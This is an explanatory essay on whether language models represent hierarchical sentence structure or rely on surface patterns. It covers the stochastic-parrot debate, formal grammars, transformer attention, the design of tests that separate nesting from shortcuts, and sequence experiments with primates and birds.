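# Do language models capture hierarchical structure or only surface patterns? Evidence from models, people and other primates

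## What the stochastic parrot claim says, and what linear and hierarchical mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Its developers adjust the values of a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, until it predicts the words of an enormous body of text well. They do not write rules of grammar into it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and most of the sentences they produce are grammatical.

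Words in a sentence group into phrases, and those phrases group into larger phrases. A program trained on word sequences might have learned this nested structure, or it might rely on simpler regularities, such as which words tend to follow which. Public argument over the two possibilities often focuses on the phrase "stochastic parrot", which people use to mean several different things.

### The phrase and its authors' clarifications

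In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) were mostly concerned with the environmental and financial costs of ever larger models and with the poorly documented web text used to train them. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a passage on why machine-generated text looks coherent to readers. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, "according to probabilistic information about how they combine" but "without any reference ...". Linguistic forms are the observable side of language, such as sounds or letters on a page. "Stochastic" means involving chance. The model draws each next word from a set of probabilities.

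According to the same passage, a model's text has no grounding in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's mind. Salvaggio (2026), in a line-by-line reading, points out that this claim is about the text's grounding, not about the model. Nothing in the passage directly addresses whether a network's internal activity contains phrases or trees.

The words about meaning repeat an argument that Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, made a year earlier with Alexander Koller in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs that each join an expression in E to a communicative intent in I, which is what the speaker wants to get across. Text contains only the expressions, so they argue that a system trained on text alone cannot learn the relation.

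Their illustration gave the work its nickname, "the octopus paper", which Elizabeth Weil uses in her *New York* magazine profile of Bender. Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and starts answering in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander, facing an angry bear, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to send. Current models routinely handle requests like that one, which counts against the story as a prediction. Their success doesn't affect the definition, because a good answer about bears is still an expression.

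Many critics have also read the parrot phrase as a prediction. Salvaggio's earlier essay *On Flocks* quotes the writer Dan Kagan-Kans, who thought "AI-as-autocomplete" was perhaps defensible in 2023 but plainly no longer thinks so. Two of the paper's authors answered such readings in posts on Medium in 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*, published in March, restated the phrase's target as the bad inference that models must be intelligent because they produce fluent language, which people associate with intelligence. She calls this "an error in logic that the framing was designed to name".

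In *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, a post that followed in May, Bender says that the phrase "stochastic parrot" is a description and not an empirical hypothesis. She also answers the objection that models write sentences nobody has written before, saying that "stochastic" already allows for new combinations. Consistent with her first point, WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities* quotes her calling the phrase "a way to make vivid" the notion that these systems do not understand.

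Evidence can still bear on the phrase even if it is a description, because descriptions can be inaccurate. Bender (2026) comes closer to a hypothesis in her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*. She proposes that the system is modelling the distribution of word forms in text, rather than reasoning, and that the people testing it misread the result as reasoning. She may be right, but the distribution of word forms in English depends on the nesting of English sentences, as the examples below show, so a program that models the distribution very well might have to track the nesting.

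### Three claims under one phrase

The forum essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* calls the critique "philosophically undead", refuted on some interpretations and still valid on others, because nobody defined it clearly. For the question of sentence structure, these are the claims to keep apart:

1. Models have no access to meaning. Nothing in their training connects words to things in the world or to what speakers intend.
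2. Models use only surface statistics: which words occur, how often, and next to or near which others, with no reference to phrases.
3. Models can hold only linearly ordered structures. Whatever the training, a network of this design could represent a string of items but never a tree.

The claim about linear order is stronger than the claim about surface statistics, because it concerns what models could ever do, not just what trained models do. A network might be able to represent trees and still rely on word-by-word statistics because those were good enough for its training text.

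Neither claim follows from the absence of meaning. A probabilistic context-free grammar, a much older device, is a list of rules such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase", each with a probability. To generate a sentence, a program picks rules at random according to those probabilities until only words remain. The procedure is stochastic and handles only forms, yet it builds a tree for every sentence. It fits the 2021 description rather well, apart from the word "haphazardly". Someone can therefore accept everything Bender says about meaning and still expect to find trees inside a language model.

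Experiments on nested sequences bear on the claims about surface statistics and linear order. They cannot settle the claim about meaning, because a tree is a fact about form and, in Bender and Koller's notation, belongs entirely to E. A compiler builds correct trees from the nested brackets in a program, but nobody thinks it knows what a variable called "salary" refers to. Failure would be just as uninformative about meaning, because some people lose much of their grammar after a stroke and still know what a spoon is.

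An example in Bender's encyclopedia article, taken from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, shows the gap between capturing a sentence's structure and understanding it. In "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence", the word "they" most likely refers to the police. With "advocated" in place of "feared", it refers to the protestors. A translator into French has to know which, because the pronoun differs. Bender grants that surface patterns can approximate the answer, but holds that the general case requires understanding the text and the social world it describes. The two sentences have the same tree, so even a system that captured structure perfectly would need other information to work out what "they" refers to.

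Part of the dispute over meaning is about how to define the word, which tests of grammar can't settle. Salvaggio defends the 2021 paper but has one quibble with its phrase "without any reference to meaning", because under some definitions, including some in media studies, meaning is exactly what these models reference.

In 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, applied the phrase to people too, tweeting "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender reads the tweet as an attempt to defuse a description that undermined OpenAI's claims. The tweet also implies that human language might rely on shallow statistics, which researchers can test in people.

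### Rules over positions and rules over phrases

One sentence can carry most of the definitions: "The dogs that the cat is watching are asleep." Drawn as a tree, slightly simplified, it looks like this:

```
Sentence
├── Noun phrase
│   ├── the dogs
│   └── Clause
│       ├── that
│       ├── Noun phrase: the cat
│       └── Verb phrase: is watching
└── Verb phrase
    └── are asleep
```

Each branching point groups words into a constituent, which acts as a unit. "The dogs that the cat is watching" is a constituent, and a speaker can replace all of it with "they". The words "watching are" do not form a constituent, even though they are next to each other.

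Linear and hierarchical rules can turn "The dogs that the cat is watching are asleep" into different yes-or-no questions. A linear rule refers to positions in the sequence, for example "move the first auxiliary verb to the front". The first auxiliary is "is", so the rule yields the ungrammatical "Is the dogs that the cat watching are asleep?" A hierarchical rule refers to nested units, for example "move the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front". That auxiliary is "are", so the rule yields "Are the dogs that the cat is watching asleep?" Both rules give the same correct question for a shorter sentence such as "The dogs are asleep". A learner that had met only sentences like this could have acquired either rule, and we could not tell which from its answers on them.

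Subject-verb agreement works the same way. "Are" is plural because "dogs" is plural, but five words separate them, including the singular noun "cat". Researchers call a noun in that position an attractor because it can lead a learner to choose the wrong verb form. The linear rule "agree with the nearest noun before the verb" gives "is". A speaker has to know which noun heads the subject of the main clause to get "are" reliably, whatever words come between them.

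The simplest model based on surface statistics is an n-gram model, which predicts the next word from a fixed number of preceding words. A version that uses two words must predict "are" from "is watching" alone, and more training text won't help because "dogs" is outside its window. A wider window can include "dogs", but a longer clause would put it out of range again. Other surface statistics don't use a window. A program could note that "dogs" appears somewhere in the sentence, which favours "are", and that "cat" appears too, which favours "is", but it would have no principled way to choose between them.

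"Linear" here refers to order in a string, not to linear algebra. Neural networks compute largely by multiplying matrices, which is linear algebra, but we can't tell from this alone whether they follow linear or hierarchical rules.

The tree also contains a clause inside a sentence and a noun phrase inside a noun phrase. Placing a structure inside another of the same kind is called recursion, and grammar sets no limit on it. "The dogs that the cat that the boy owns is watching are asleep" adds another level and is already hard to read. "This is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat" is just as recursive but easier to read, because each new clause comes at the end of the previous one instead of interrupting it.

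The difficult kind is centre-embedding, which is nesting in the middle of a sequence. The subjects come in the order dogs, cat, boy, and their verbs in the order owns, is, are. The last element opened is the first closed, as in the brackets { [ ] }. In cross-serial order, the first element opened is the first closed, as in { [ } ]. English comes close to this with "Ann and Ben ordered tea and coffee respectively", and ordinary grammar in Dutch and Swiss German puts some nouns and their verbs in this order. The two bracket strings differ only in the order of their closing brackets, which makes them convenient for experiments.

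### Levels of grammar and the memory they need

Mathematicians and linguists sort grammars into levels by the patterns they can describe, and each level corresponds to a kind of memory. The lowest level that matters here is the finite-state grammar. A machine that implements one has a fixed number of states, and its current state is its only memory. That is enough for a pattern like ABABAB, where the machine only has to track whether an A or a B comes next. N-gram models belong at this level, and their state is the last few words.

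No finite-state machine can recognize the pattern AⁿBⁿ, which is any number of As followed by the same number of Bs. If a machine has k states, then among the k + 1 inputs containing from 0 to k As, at least two, with different counts i and j, must leave it in the same state. From there, it responds identically to whatever follows. If it accepts i As followed by i Bs, as it should, it also accepts j As followed by i Bs, which breaks the pattern.

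A context-free grammar generates the pattern with two rules. One rewrites the symbol S as A S B, and the other rewrites S as A B. Using the first rule twice and then the second gives AAABBB. The first rule is recursive because S appears on both sides. The grammar is called "context-free" because each rule applies to its symbol regardless of what surrounds it.

The matching memory is a stack, which returns the most recent item first, like a pile of plates. In the example sentence, a reader with a stack would put down "dogs, plural" and then put "cat, singular" on top. The reader would remove "cat" on reaching "is", and then "dogs" on reaching "are". Cross-serial order needs a queue, which returns the oldest item first. Context-free grammars cannot match an unlimited number of pairs in cross-serial order. That requires a grammar one level up, which linguists call "mildly context-sensitive".

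These results assume sequences of unlimited length, but no animal, person or computer has unlimited memory. If nesting depth is capped, a finite-state machine can recognise the same sequences as a machine with a stack. For example, with two kinds of bracket and at most three open at any time, a stack can have only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 different contents, so a finite-state machine can give each its own state, plus one for errors. No finite set of test items can therefore prove that a learner has a context-free grammar in the strict sense. Researchers can still test whether the learner handles depths and combinations it has never met, as a stack would, or only those it could have memorised.

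### How a transformer predicts the next word

Current language models use a neural network design called the transformer. Suppose such a model has to supply the next word after "The dogs that the cat is watching".

The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers learned during training, for each token. It also supplies each token's position, because the rest of the model would otherwise be largely insensitive to order.

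Each position now has its own vector, which passes through a series of layers, often dozens. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and later layers can use the information that earlier layers added to it.

Attention is the step that moves information between positions. From the vector at each position the layer computes three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it compares the query at i with the key at every permitted position j and turns the comparisons into weights:

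weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) ÷ Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d), with j ≤ i and m ≤ i

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and the dot product qᵢ · kⱼ is large when the two vectors match well. The weights for each position add up to one. The layer averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at position i. Each layer runs several of these computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own learned matrices. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately and adds its result to the residual stream.

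The condition that j may not exceed i is called the causal mask. It lets each position receive information only from itself and earlier positions. Without it, the network could copy the next word during training instead of learning to predict it. Because of the mask, the vector at "dogs" cannot reflect the clause that follows, so only vectors at "watching" or later can represent the whole phrase "the dogs that the cat is watching".

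After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. If training has gone well, "are" gets a higher probability than "is" here. The program picks a token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In basic training, the network processes real text with no phrases marked or trees drawn, and an algorithm slightly changes all the network's adjustable values so that the token that actually came next becomes a little more probable.

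Layers matter because one can build on another. A head in an early layer could use the word "that" to record, at the position of "cat", that this noun is inside a clause. A head in a later layer, working at "watching", could use that record to skip "cat" and take the plural from "dogs". The same design also allows the network to learn a cruder rule, such as that the first noun in a sentence usually determines the verb's number. Unlike an n-gram model, a transformer has direct access to every earlier word within its maximum text length. But it has no built-in stack and no component that builds trees, and some theorists argue from this that it can only represent linearly ordered formats.

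## How a test can separate hierarchical processing from surface shortcuts

A transformer that continues "The dogs that the cat is watching" with "are" may have identified the noun that heads the subject, or it may have copied the number of the first noun. Either method would produce the same answer. Experiments on people and animals have this problem too. *Origins of Hierarchical Logical Reasoning* (Dedhe, Clatterbuck and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes hierarchical behaviour, which an experimenter can observe, from the mechanism behind it, which might not be hierarchical. Baboons live in ranked societies, but simple linear inferences could be enough to sustain a ranking: if A outranks B and B outranks C, then A outranks C.

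Experimenters list the strategies that could produce the right answer, then look for items on which those strategies disagree. Researchers call these items a generalisation set. If the training material fits several strategies, a learner's answers on the generalisation set show which one it acquired. The method can only rule out strategies that experimenters thought to list, and critics regularly think of others.

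### Counting, switching and pairing

Much of this work uses artificial grammar learning, in which learners are exposed to sequences that follow a hidden rule and then tested on new ones. In 2004 Tecumseh Fitch and Marc Hauser used AⁿBⁿ, the pattern that no finite-state machine can recognise at unlimited length. Petkov and ten Cate (2019) describe the experiment in *Structured Sequence Learning*, their review of animal studies. Adults and cotton-top tamarins, which are small monkeys, heard strings of syllables in which a man spoke one category and a woman spoke the other. Some heard AABB and AAABBB, while others heard ABAB and ABABAB. The experimenters then played strings that followed or broke the pattern. People told the two patterns apart whichever one they had heard first. The tamarins noticed only violations of the alternating pattern, which looked like evidence that they lacked a kind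 of grammar that people have.

But nobody needs a stack to pass this test. AABB and AAABBB switch voices once, while ABAB and ABABAB switch three or five times, so a listener can simply notice the number of switches. Counting the As and then checking for the same number of Bs works too. Neither strategy connects a particular A to a particular B, as a speaker connects "dogs" to "are". To test for such connections, the experimenter has to give each A its own partner, which the subscripts mark here. Suppose a learner has met strings like A₁A₂B₂B₁ and A₁A₂A₃B₃B₂B₁:

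| Strategy | A₁B₁A₂B₂ | A₁A₂A₃B₃B₂ | A₁A₂A₃B₃B₁B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listen for a single switch from A to B | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Count the As, then expect as many Bs | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Match the pairs from the inside out | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The 2004 test contained only violations like A₁B₁A₂B₂, on which all three strategies agree. In *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians*, Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues (2020) report that later experimenters used similar methods but added violations like A₁A₂A₃B₃B₁B₂, which people did not notice. They had probably been counting or listening for the switch, so the difference between people and tamarins is weak evidence about nesting. Fitch himself accepts part of the criticism. In *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*, Fitch and Friederici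 (2012) say that researchers have sometimes used AⁿBⁿ for questions to which it is poorly suited.

A pairing violation needs careful construction, because a bad one gives itself away. McCoy, Culbertson and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite use of finite means?*, taught people an invented language in which "zin" goes with "som", "id" with "ot", "brin" with "plom" and "gri" with "klo". The string "zin id brin gri klo plom ot som" is grammatical. They made violations by swapping two words in the second half, as in "zin id brin gri klo ot plom som", and checked that each violation kept these properties:

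1. It has as many A words as B words, so counting does not help.
2. Every two neighbouring words can also be neighbours in some grammatical string, so knowledge of local transitions does not help.
3. Every word's partner is present somewhere, so a learner who treats the string as an unordered set cannot detect the problem.

The swap must leave the innermost pair intact. If "klo" and "plom" changed places, "gri" would stand next to "plom", which never happens in the language, so a learner who knew only which words can be neighbours would reject the string. In a two-pair string, A₁A₂B₂B₁, the only way to swap the closing words gives A₁A₂B₁B₂, which puts A₂ next to B₁. A yes-or-no test that rules out all of these shortcuts therefore needs at least three pairs.

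### Putting brackets in order

Ferrigno and colleagues had subjects produce a sequence instead of giving yes-or-no answers. Four brackets appeared in random positions on a touchscreen, and the subject had to touch them in order. Subjects trained on two lists, { ( ) } and { [ ] }. The test then combined the two inner pairs, ( ) and [ ], which subjects had never seen together. During the test, the experimenters gave positive feedback for any order.

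Four symbols can be ordered in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. Two of these orders are centre-embedded, ( [ ] ) and [ ( ) ], so a subject touching brackets at random would produce a centre-embedded order 8.3 per cent of the time. But a subject could also have learned only to touch opening brackets first, because they came before closing ones in both training lists. That rule allows four orders, since the two openers can go in either order and so can the two closers. Two of the four are centre-embedded and two are crossed, as in ( [ ) ], so the baseline for this strategy is 50 per cent.

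Another subject might have learned which symbol followed which. In training, ")" always came straight after "(", and "]" straight after "[". Following those links gives "( ) [ ]" or "[ ] ( )", neither of which is centre-embedded. But a subject could combine the two habits by touching the openers first and then the learned follower of the last opener it touched. It would then always produce a centre-embedded order, without needing a stack or any idea of nesting.

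With six symbols there are 720 possible orders, and the shortcuts do worse:

| Strategy | Four symbols: centre-embedded orders | Six symbols: centre-embedded orders |
|---|---|---|
| Touch at random | 2 of 24 (8.3%) | 6 of 720 (0.8%) |
| Openers first | 2 of 4 (50%) | 6 of 36 (16.7%) |
| Follow learned neighbours | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| Openers first, then one learned neighbour, then guess | 2 of 2 (100%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
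| Nest the pairs | 2 of 2 (100%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |

The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. In their first test, the three monkeys in this study produced centre-embedded orders on 47 of 180 trials, far more than the 15 or so expected from random touching. But they also produced crossed orders on 50 trials. An "openers first" strategy would make half of these 97 responses centre-embedded, and 47 were.

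Liao, Brecht and colleagues (2022), in *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, moved to six symbols partly because the combined habit becomes a less plausible explanation as sequences get longer. As in the monkeys' test, each closing bracket had a border around it. The psychologist Arnaud Rey objected in Scientific American that the borders could have taught the birds to choose opening brackets first. That is possible, but Liao replied that the crows still had to pair the brackets correctly. A bird that had learned only to choose opening brackets first would score 50 per cent with four symbols and less with six.

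### New symbols, new words and greater depth

A subject that has never seen the symbols cannot have learned which one follows which. Ferrigno and colleagues therefore gave their monkeys 30 further lists made of unfamiliar brackets and analysed only the first five attempts at each, which they rewarded regardless of order. This rules out memory for particular transitions, but not a habit such as "openers first, then the symbol that looks most like the last one", which also gives perfect scores with two pairs. After the fifth attempt, the experimenters rewarded only centre-embedded orders, so the monkeys also got more practice with the pattern from one list to the next.

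Invented words serve a similar purpose in language tests. In "The mouse that the cat chased squeaked", a reader can guess from knowledge of mice which animal squeaked, and "mouse" and "squeaked" may have appeared together thousands of times in a language model's training data. Nobody has such associations with "gri" and "klo", but new ones form quickly. People are sensitive to how often words occur in pairs and triples, according to *Implicit Learning of Recursive Context-Free Grammars*, so experimenters have to balance those frequencies even in an invented language. Petkov and ten Cate also point out that people struggle to learn hierarchical patterns made of meaningless items, so a poor score on invented words may be weak evidence of how well a person or model handles ordinary sentences.

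Testing learners on deeper embedding than they saw in training can show whether they acquired a general rule or a list of patterns. McCoy and colleagues trained people on up to two levels of embedding and tested them on three. A learner whose grammar stopped at two levels should reject every three-level string, and so score zero on the grammatical ones. Guessing gives 50 per cent. Only a learner that extended the pattern should accept most of the grammatical strings and reject most of the violations.

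Some researchers asked people "is this a sentence of the language?" rather than "which of these two is better?", because a person whose grammar stopped at two levels might still find a correct three-level string less bad than a scrambled one. They see the same problem in the bracket task, where the subject must produce an answer but may think all the options are wrong. Dedhe and colleagues prefer production because the subject has to find the right order among many wrong ones, while a yes-or-no guess is right half the time. Both criticisms are valid. Tests of language models often rely on relative judgements too. Researchers check whether a model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", and a model can pass while giving both words a tiny probability.

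### Attractors

In ordinary sentences, attractors reveal when a learner is using the rule "agree with the nearest noun". *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?* gives the example "The keys to the cabinet are". The nearest-noun rule wrongly picks "is" here, but it correctly picks "are" after "The keys to the cabinets". If an experimenter uses every combination of singular and plural for the two nouns equally often, a learner with this rule scores 50 per cent overall, and all its errors fall on the sentences where the nouns differ in number. Average accuracy on ordinary text would not show this pattern clearly, because the nearest noun gives the right verb form in most sentences.

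The sentence about the keys doesn't expose a learner that uses the first noun, but a sentence with two verbs can expose both this rule and the nearest-noun rule. In "The dogs that the cat is watching are asleep", the nearest-noun rule gives the right form for "is" and the wrong one for "are", while the first-noun rule does the opposite. A learner that gets both verbs right in all four combinations of singular and plural isn't using either rule for both verbs. It might still have memorised the template "first noun with last verb, second noun with first verb", so experimenters also vary the construction and the depth of embedding.

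### Errors, response times and models of strategies

Errors can also help show which strategy a subject is using. In the bracket task, a subject that produces ( [ ) ] is probably putting openers first, while one that produces [ ] is probably following learned neighbours. The effect of string length can also help distinguish strategies. A learner that tracks nested pairs should do worse on longer strings, because it has more pairs to remember. One that listens for the switch from A to B should do better, because a longer alternating string contains more switches and is easier to tell apart from a nested one. Liao and colleagues cite an experiment with spoken syllables in which people improved with length, which suggests that they weren't tracking nested pairs.

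Response times can distinguish kinds of memory even when every answer is correct. Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025), in *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, worked out the response times that a stack and a queue would each predict. Suppose a subject has touched three openers and now has to close them in centre-embedded order. With a stack, the item needed is always on top, so the subject doesn't have to search for it, and the three closing touches should take about the same time. With a queue that can be entered only from the front, the subject must step through three items to reach the last opener, then two, then one, so the touches should get faster. In cross-serial order the predictions swap, because the queue is easy to use and the stack takes extra work to reverse.

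To weigh all the responses together, researchers fit formal models of the rival strategies to the same data. In a simplified case, a subject that nests perfectly produces each of the two centre-embedded orders with probability 1/2, while a subject that knows only "openers first" produces each of its four orders with probability 1/4. Each centre-embedded response is therefore twice as likely under nesting, and three in a row favour nesting by 8 to 1. But a crossed response has probability zero under perfect nesting, so the model has to allow for slips of the finger, or a single accidental crossed response would rule out that hypothesis.

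Ferrigno and colleagues considered 12 strategies, gave each the same prior probability, and assumed that a slip replaces the intended bracket with one of the other three at random. Their Bayesian analysis estimated how often each subject used each strategy and how often it slipped. This is much better than comparing a score with chance, but no statistical analysis can separate strategies that predict the same responses. With two familiar pairs, nesting and "openers first, then the learned neighbour" predict the same responses, so the experimenter needs different items to tell them apart.

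### N-gram baselines and tree-grams

To check whether surface statistics are enough to pass a test, experimenters usually run an n-gram model on the same items they give the language model. If the n-gram model passes, the items can be solved without representing phrases. If it fails and a transformer passes, the transformer must have something the n-gram model lacks, but that may just be a longer memory rather than a tree.

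The n-gram model may also fail simply because it has too little training data. The simplest version counts how often each word followed each context in its training text. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, there are about 67 million possible two-token contexts and about 2.5 × 10²⁷ seven-token contexts. Any corpus contains only a tiny fraction of the seven-token contexts, so the counts become too sparse while the contexts are still short. A transformer that beats this baseline does so partly because it makes better use of limited data.

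In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) offer a stronger baseline called a tree-gram. It still predicts a token from at most n − 1 preceding ones, but it represents each token as a vector and combines neighbouring vectors in layers, roughly halving their number each time, until it has a summary of the whole window. The value of n controls how many preceding tokens the model can use, and the length of the vectors controls how much information it can store. They trained tree-grams mainly on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories, and measured loss, which is lower when a model gives the actual next token a higher probability.

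With windows of up to about eight tokens, tree-grams predicted nearly as well as Das and colleagues think is possible. They estimated this limit from several neural language models that converged on the same loss. The other n-gram methods did much worse. At longer windows, up to the 32 tokens they tested, tree-grams still beat the other n-gram methods but fell behind deep transformers. Researchers can therefore now compare a transformer with a nearly optimal short-window predictor, instead of one limited by too little data.

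This also shows how long test sentences need to be. In "The dogs that the cat is watching are asleep", the six words before "are" include "dogs", so a good predictor with an eight-token context could choose the right verb. In "The dogs that the cat on the roof of the old barn is watching are asleep", the context would have to cover 13 words to include "dogs", which is more than that predictor can use.

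A traditional n-gram model has a short window and no grouping, so its failures could come from either. A tree-gram also has a short window but does some grouping, so if it passed a test, that would not show that the test can be passed without hierarchy. It also would not show that the model had found phrases, because its groupings come from the architecture. Das and colleagues tried seven arrangements and found that all reached nearly the same overall loss. When they let the network learn which of 36,720 arrangements to use, it settled mostly on a few, but the random starting point determined which. They explicitly infer no linguistic meaning from the shapes. They measured prediction in general rather than agreement or nesting, so the most relevant comparison here, between a tree-gram and a transformer on the same attractor sentences, remains to be made.

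### What passes and failures can show

Even a learner that passes every control may not be building trees. Linguists distinguish a grammar's weak generative capacity, the set of strings it can produce, from its strong generative capacity, the structures it assigns to them. Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey say that artificial grammar studies like theirs concern only the weak kind, not what hierarchical structure, if any, participants assign. A person who sees ( { [ ] } ) all at once might simply notice that it is symmetrical. The brackets also differ from a sentence in that an embedded clause such as "that the cat is watching" specifies which dogs we mean, while the inner brackets don't specify anything about the outer ones. *Exploring the neurobiology of Merge at a basic level* makes the related objection that associating one item with another does not by itself create a higher unit containing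 both.

A failure is also ambiguous, because the learner may lack the knowledge or may be unable to apply it. Competence is what a learner's knowledge would allow it to do without limits on memory and attention, and performance is what it actually does. Someone who knows long multiplication may get a six-digit problem wrong in their head but right on paper. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky say that people struggle with deeply nested sentences because working memory is limited, even though the grammar allows unlimited nesting. Christiansen (1994), in *Infinite Languages, Finite Minds*, rejects the distinction between competence and performance and argues that recurrent neural networks, which are finite-state systems, can model how people process language.

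The distinction is useful but easy to abuse, because it lets people blame any failure on memory. That explanation needs independent evidence, such as whether a person who fails at mental multiplication succeeds with paper. McCoy and colleagues similarly displayed each test string in full, so that nobody had to remember its beginning. Ferrigno and colleagues used their model to estimate performance without slips, and the monkeys' estimated rate of centre-embedding after extra training rose from 26 to 38 per cent. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions about slips, whereas giving a subject more time or a visible record tests the memory explanation directly.

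Instructions can change the outcome too. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people extended a nested pattern to new lengths only if the instructions said that longer sequences were possible. Researchers cannot give an animal that hint. Liao and colleagues did not test their crows at an untrained depth, partly because it is unclear how a bird would know what to do, even if it understood recursion in principle. They compare this to children who learn "one", then "two", then "three" before they understand that counting goes on. In the 2004 experiment, people said whether a string matched the pattern, while the experimenters watched whether the tamarins looked towards a loudspeaker, and a tamarin may notice a difference without being interested enough to look.

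Ferrigno and colleagues kept verbal instructions to a minimum and used much the same procedure for every group, but the groups' training still differed. Children saw a demonstration of each training list, while the monkeys needed an average of 1,368 trials per list and had already ordered pictures in earlier experiments. Tests of language models need the same care, because a model given only a test string has had neither the instructions nor the practice that people get. The cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen addressed this mismatch by giving models worked examples in the prompt.

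The rules for excluding subjects must also be the same for people and models. Ferrigno and colleagues excluded 15 children and 16 Tsimane' adults, members of an Indigenous group in Bolivia, because they had not learned the training lists. McCoy and colleagues based their main conclusion on the 30 of 103 participants who had learned the pattern at the trained depths. Both decisions make sense if the question is how successful learners generalise. But comparing those selected people with every answer from a language model would favour the people.

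## Sequence experiments with monkeys, baboons and crows

Monkeys and crows have no human language, so experiments with them show how far general learning and memory can go in producing nested sequences. Nesting does not depend on language if an animal can learn to produce these sequences. If the animal does so using only association and short-term memory, then nested output is weak evidence that a monkey, a person or a language model represents the sequence as a tree.

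### Tamarins and songbirds

Fitch and Hauser's tamarins, unlike people, missed violations of AⁿBⁿ, but the people probably noticed them without using nested structure. Some evidence for this comes from Perruchet and Rey (2005), who repeated the experiment with people and got the same result. When they changed the procedure so that people could succeed only by using the nested structure, people no longer showed any sign of learning. Perruchet and Rey called it "a conceptual dead end" to look for the reason other primates lack language in a framework built on Chomsky's levels of grammar.

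Unlike the tamarins, starlings and zebra finches have learned to tell ABAB from AABB, according to Petkov and ten Cate, but most of the finches relied on local details, such as the repeated A in AABB, and failed with new kinds of sound. Keas, which are parrots, learned a similar task with shapes by looking for a B followed by an A, which occurs only in the alternating pattern. Petkov and ten Cate concluded in 2019 that no animal experiment had yet provided unambiguous evidence of hierarchical learning.

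### Baboons that answer the latest item first

In *Centre-embedded structures are a by-product of associative learning and working memory constraints*, Rey, Perruchet and Fagot (2012) trained baboons intensively on pairs of shapes, teaching them to choose B₁ after A₁ and B₂ after A₂. In the test, a baboon saw A₁ and then A₂, and had to choose the partner of each on a touchscreen. The training favoured neither order, but the baboons most often chose B₂ and then B₁, completing the centre-embedded sequence A₁A₂B₂B₁.

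Rey and colleagues explain the order of the baboons' choices by memory rather than grammar. Each A shape reminds the baboon of the B shape paired with it. The last A shape is freshest in memory, so the baboon chooses its partner, B₂, first, which leaves only B₁. The researchers suggest that human recursion may come partly or even entirely from the same limits on memory.

In a reply, *What baboons can (not) tell us about natural language grammars*, Poletiek, Fitz and Bocanegra (2016) attribute the baboons' responses to a trained association and a habit of responding to the most recent stimulus first. The two sides agree on much of this, but differ over how much of human grammar such mechanisms could explain. The experiment provides little evidence on that question because the baboons never had to extend the pattern to pairs they had not learned.

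The baboons' method would work on some English sentences. In "The dogs that the cat is watching are asleep", it would match the first verb with "cat", the more recent noun, and the second with "dogs". But after "The keys to the cabinet", it would pick "cabinet" and produce "is" instead of "are". Sentences in which an attractor has no verb of its own are therefore a better test of phrase structure than sentences with nested noun-verb pairs.

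In *Sequences and animal intelligence*, Lind and Jon-And (2025) think that fading memory explains much more than this one experiment. On their account, which they support with a meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments, animals store a sequence as an unordered collection of memory traces that fade with time. In one of their examples, zebra finches had learned to respond to ABA and BAB but not to AAB, ABB, BAA or BBA. The experimenters then played longer strings to test whether the birds had learned the rule "starts and ends with the same sound". The finches mostly ignored ABBA and BAAB, which follow the rule, and responded to ABAB and BABA, which break it. Their responses matched what they had learned to do for the last three sounds of each string. For example, ABBA ends in BBA, which they had learned to ignore, and ABAB ends in BAB, which they had learned to respond to.

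### Macaques and mirror order

Jiang, Long and colleagues (2018), in *Production of Supra-regular Spatial Sequences by Macaque Monkeys*, had two macaques produce sequences instead of classifying them. Dots flashed one after another at two or three of six places on a hexagon. After a delay, a cue signalled whether the monkey should touch those places in the same order (ABC, then ABC) or in mirror order (ABC, then CBA). Mirror order is centre-embedded, with each item paired with its own repeat. By the end of training, one monkey was right on more than 92 per cent of trials and the other on more than 82 per cent. Random touching would reproduce a three-place sequence once in 120 attempts.

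The monkeys then applied the mirror rule to sequences they had not practised, to sequences of four places instead of three, and to new layouts, including a straight line and dots scattered at random. One of them also tried five places and did better than chance. Correct answers still earned rewards during these tests, so the monkeys could have learned as they went along. But they were already above chance in the first 30 trials of each test and did not improve significantly over the first 150. Jiang and colleagues also found that the monkeys scored higher than would an animal that remembered the places but not their order, or one that remembered only the last place and guessed the rest.

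In a harder version, one monkey saw a single starting place and had to take two steps clockwise, then return through all three places in reverse. It reached 92 per cent correct after 27 blocks of training and transferred the routine to other shapes, such as an octagon. The routine combines two rules, "next" and "mirror", and a lookup table of practised sequences could not combine them.

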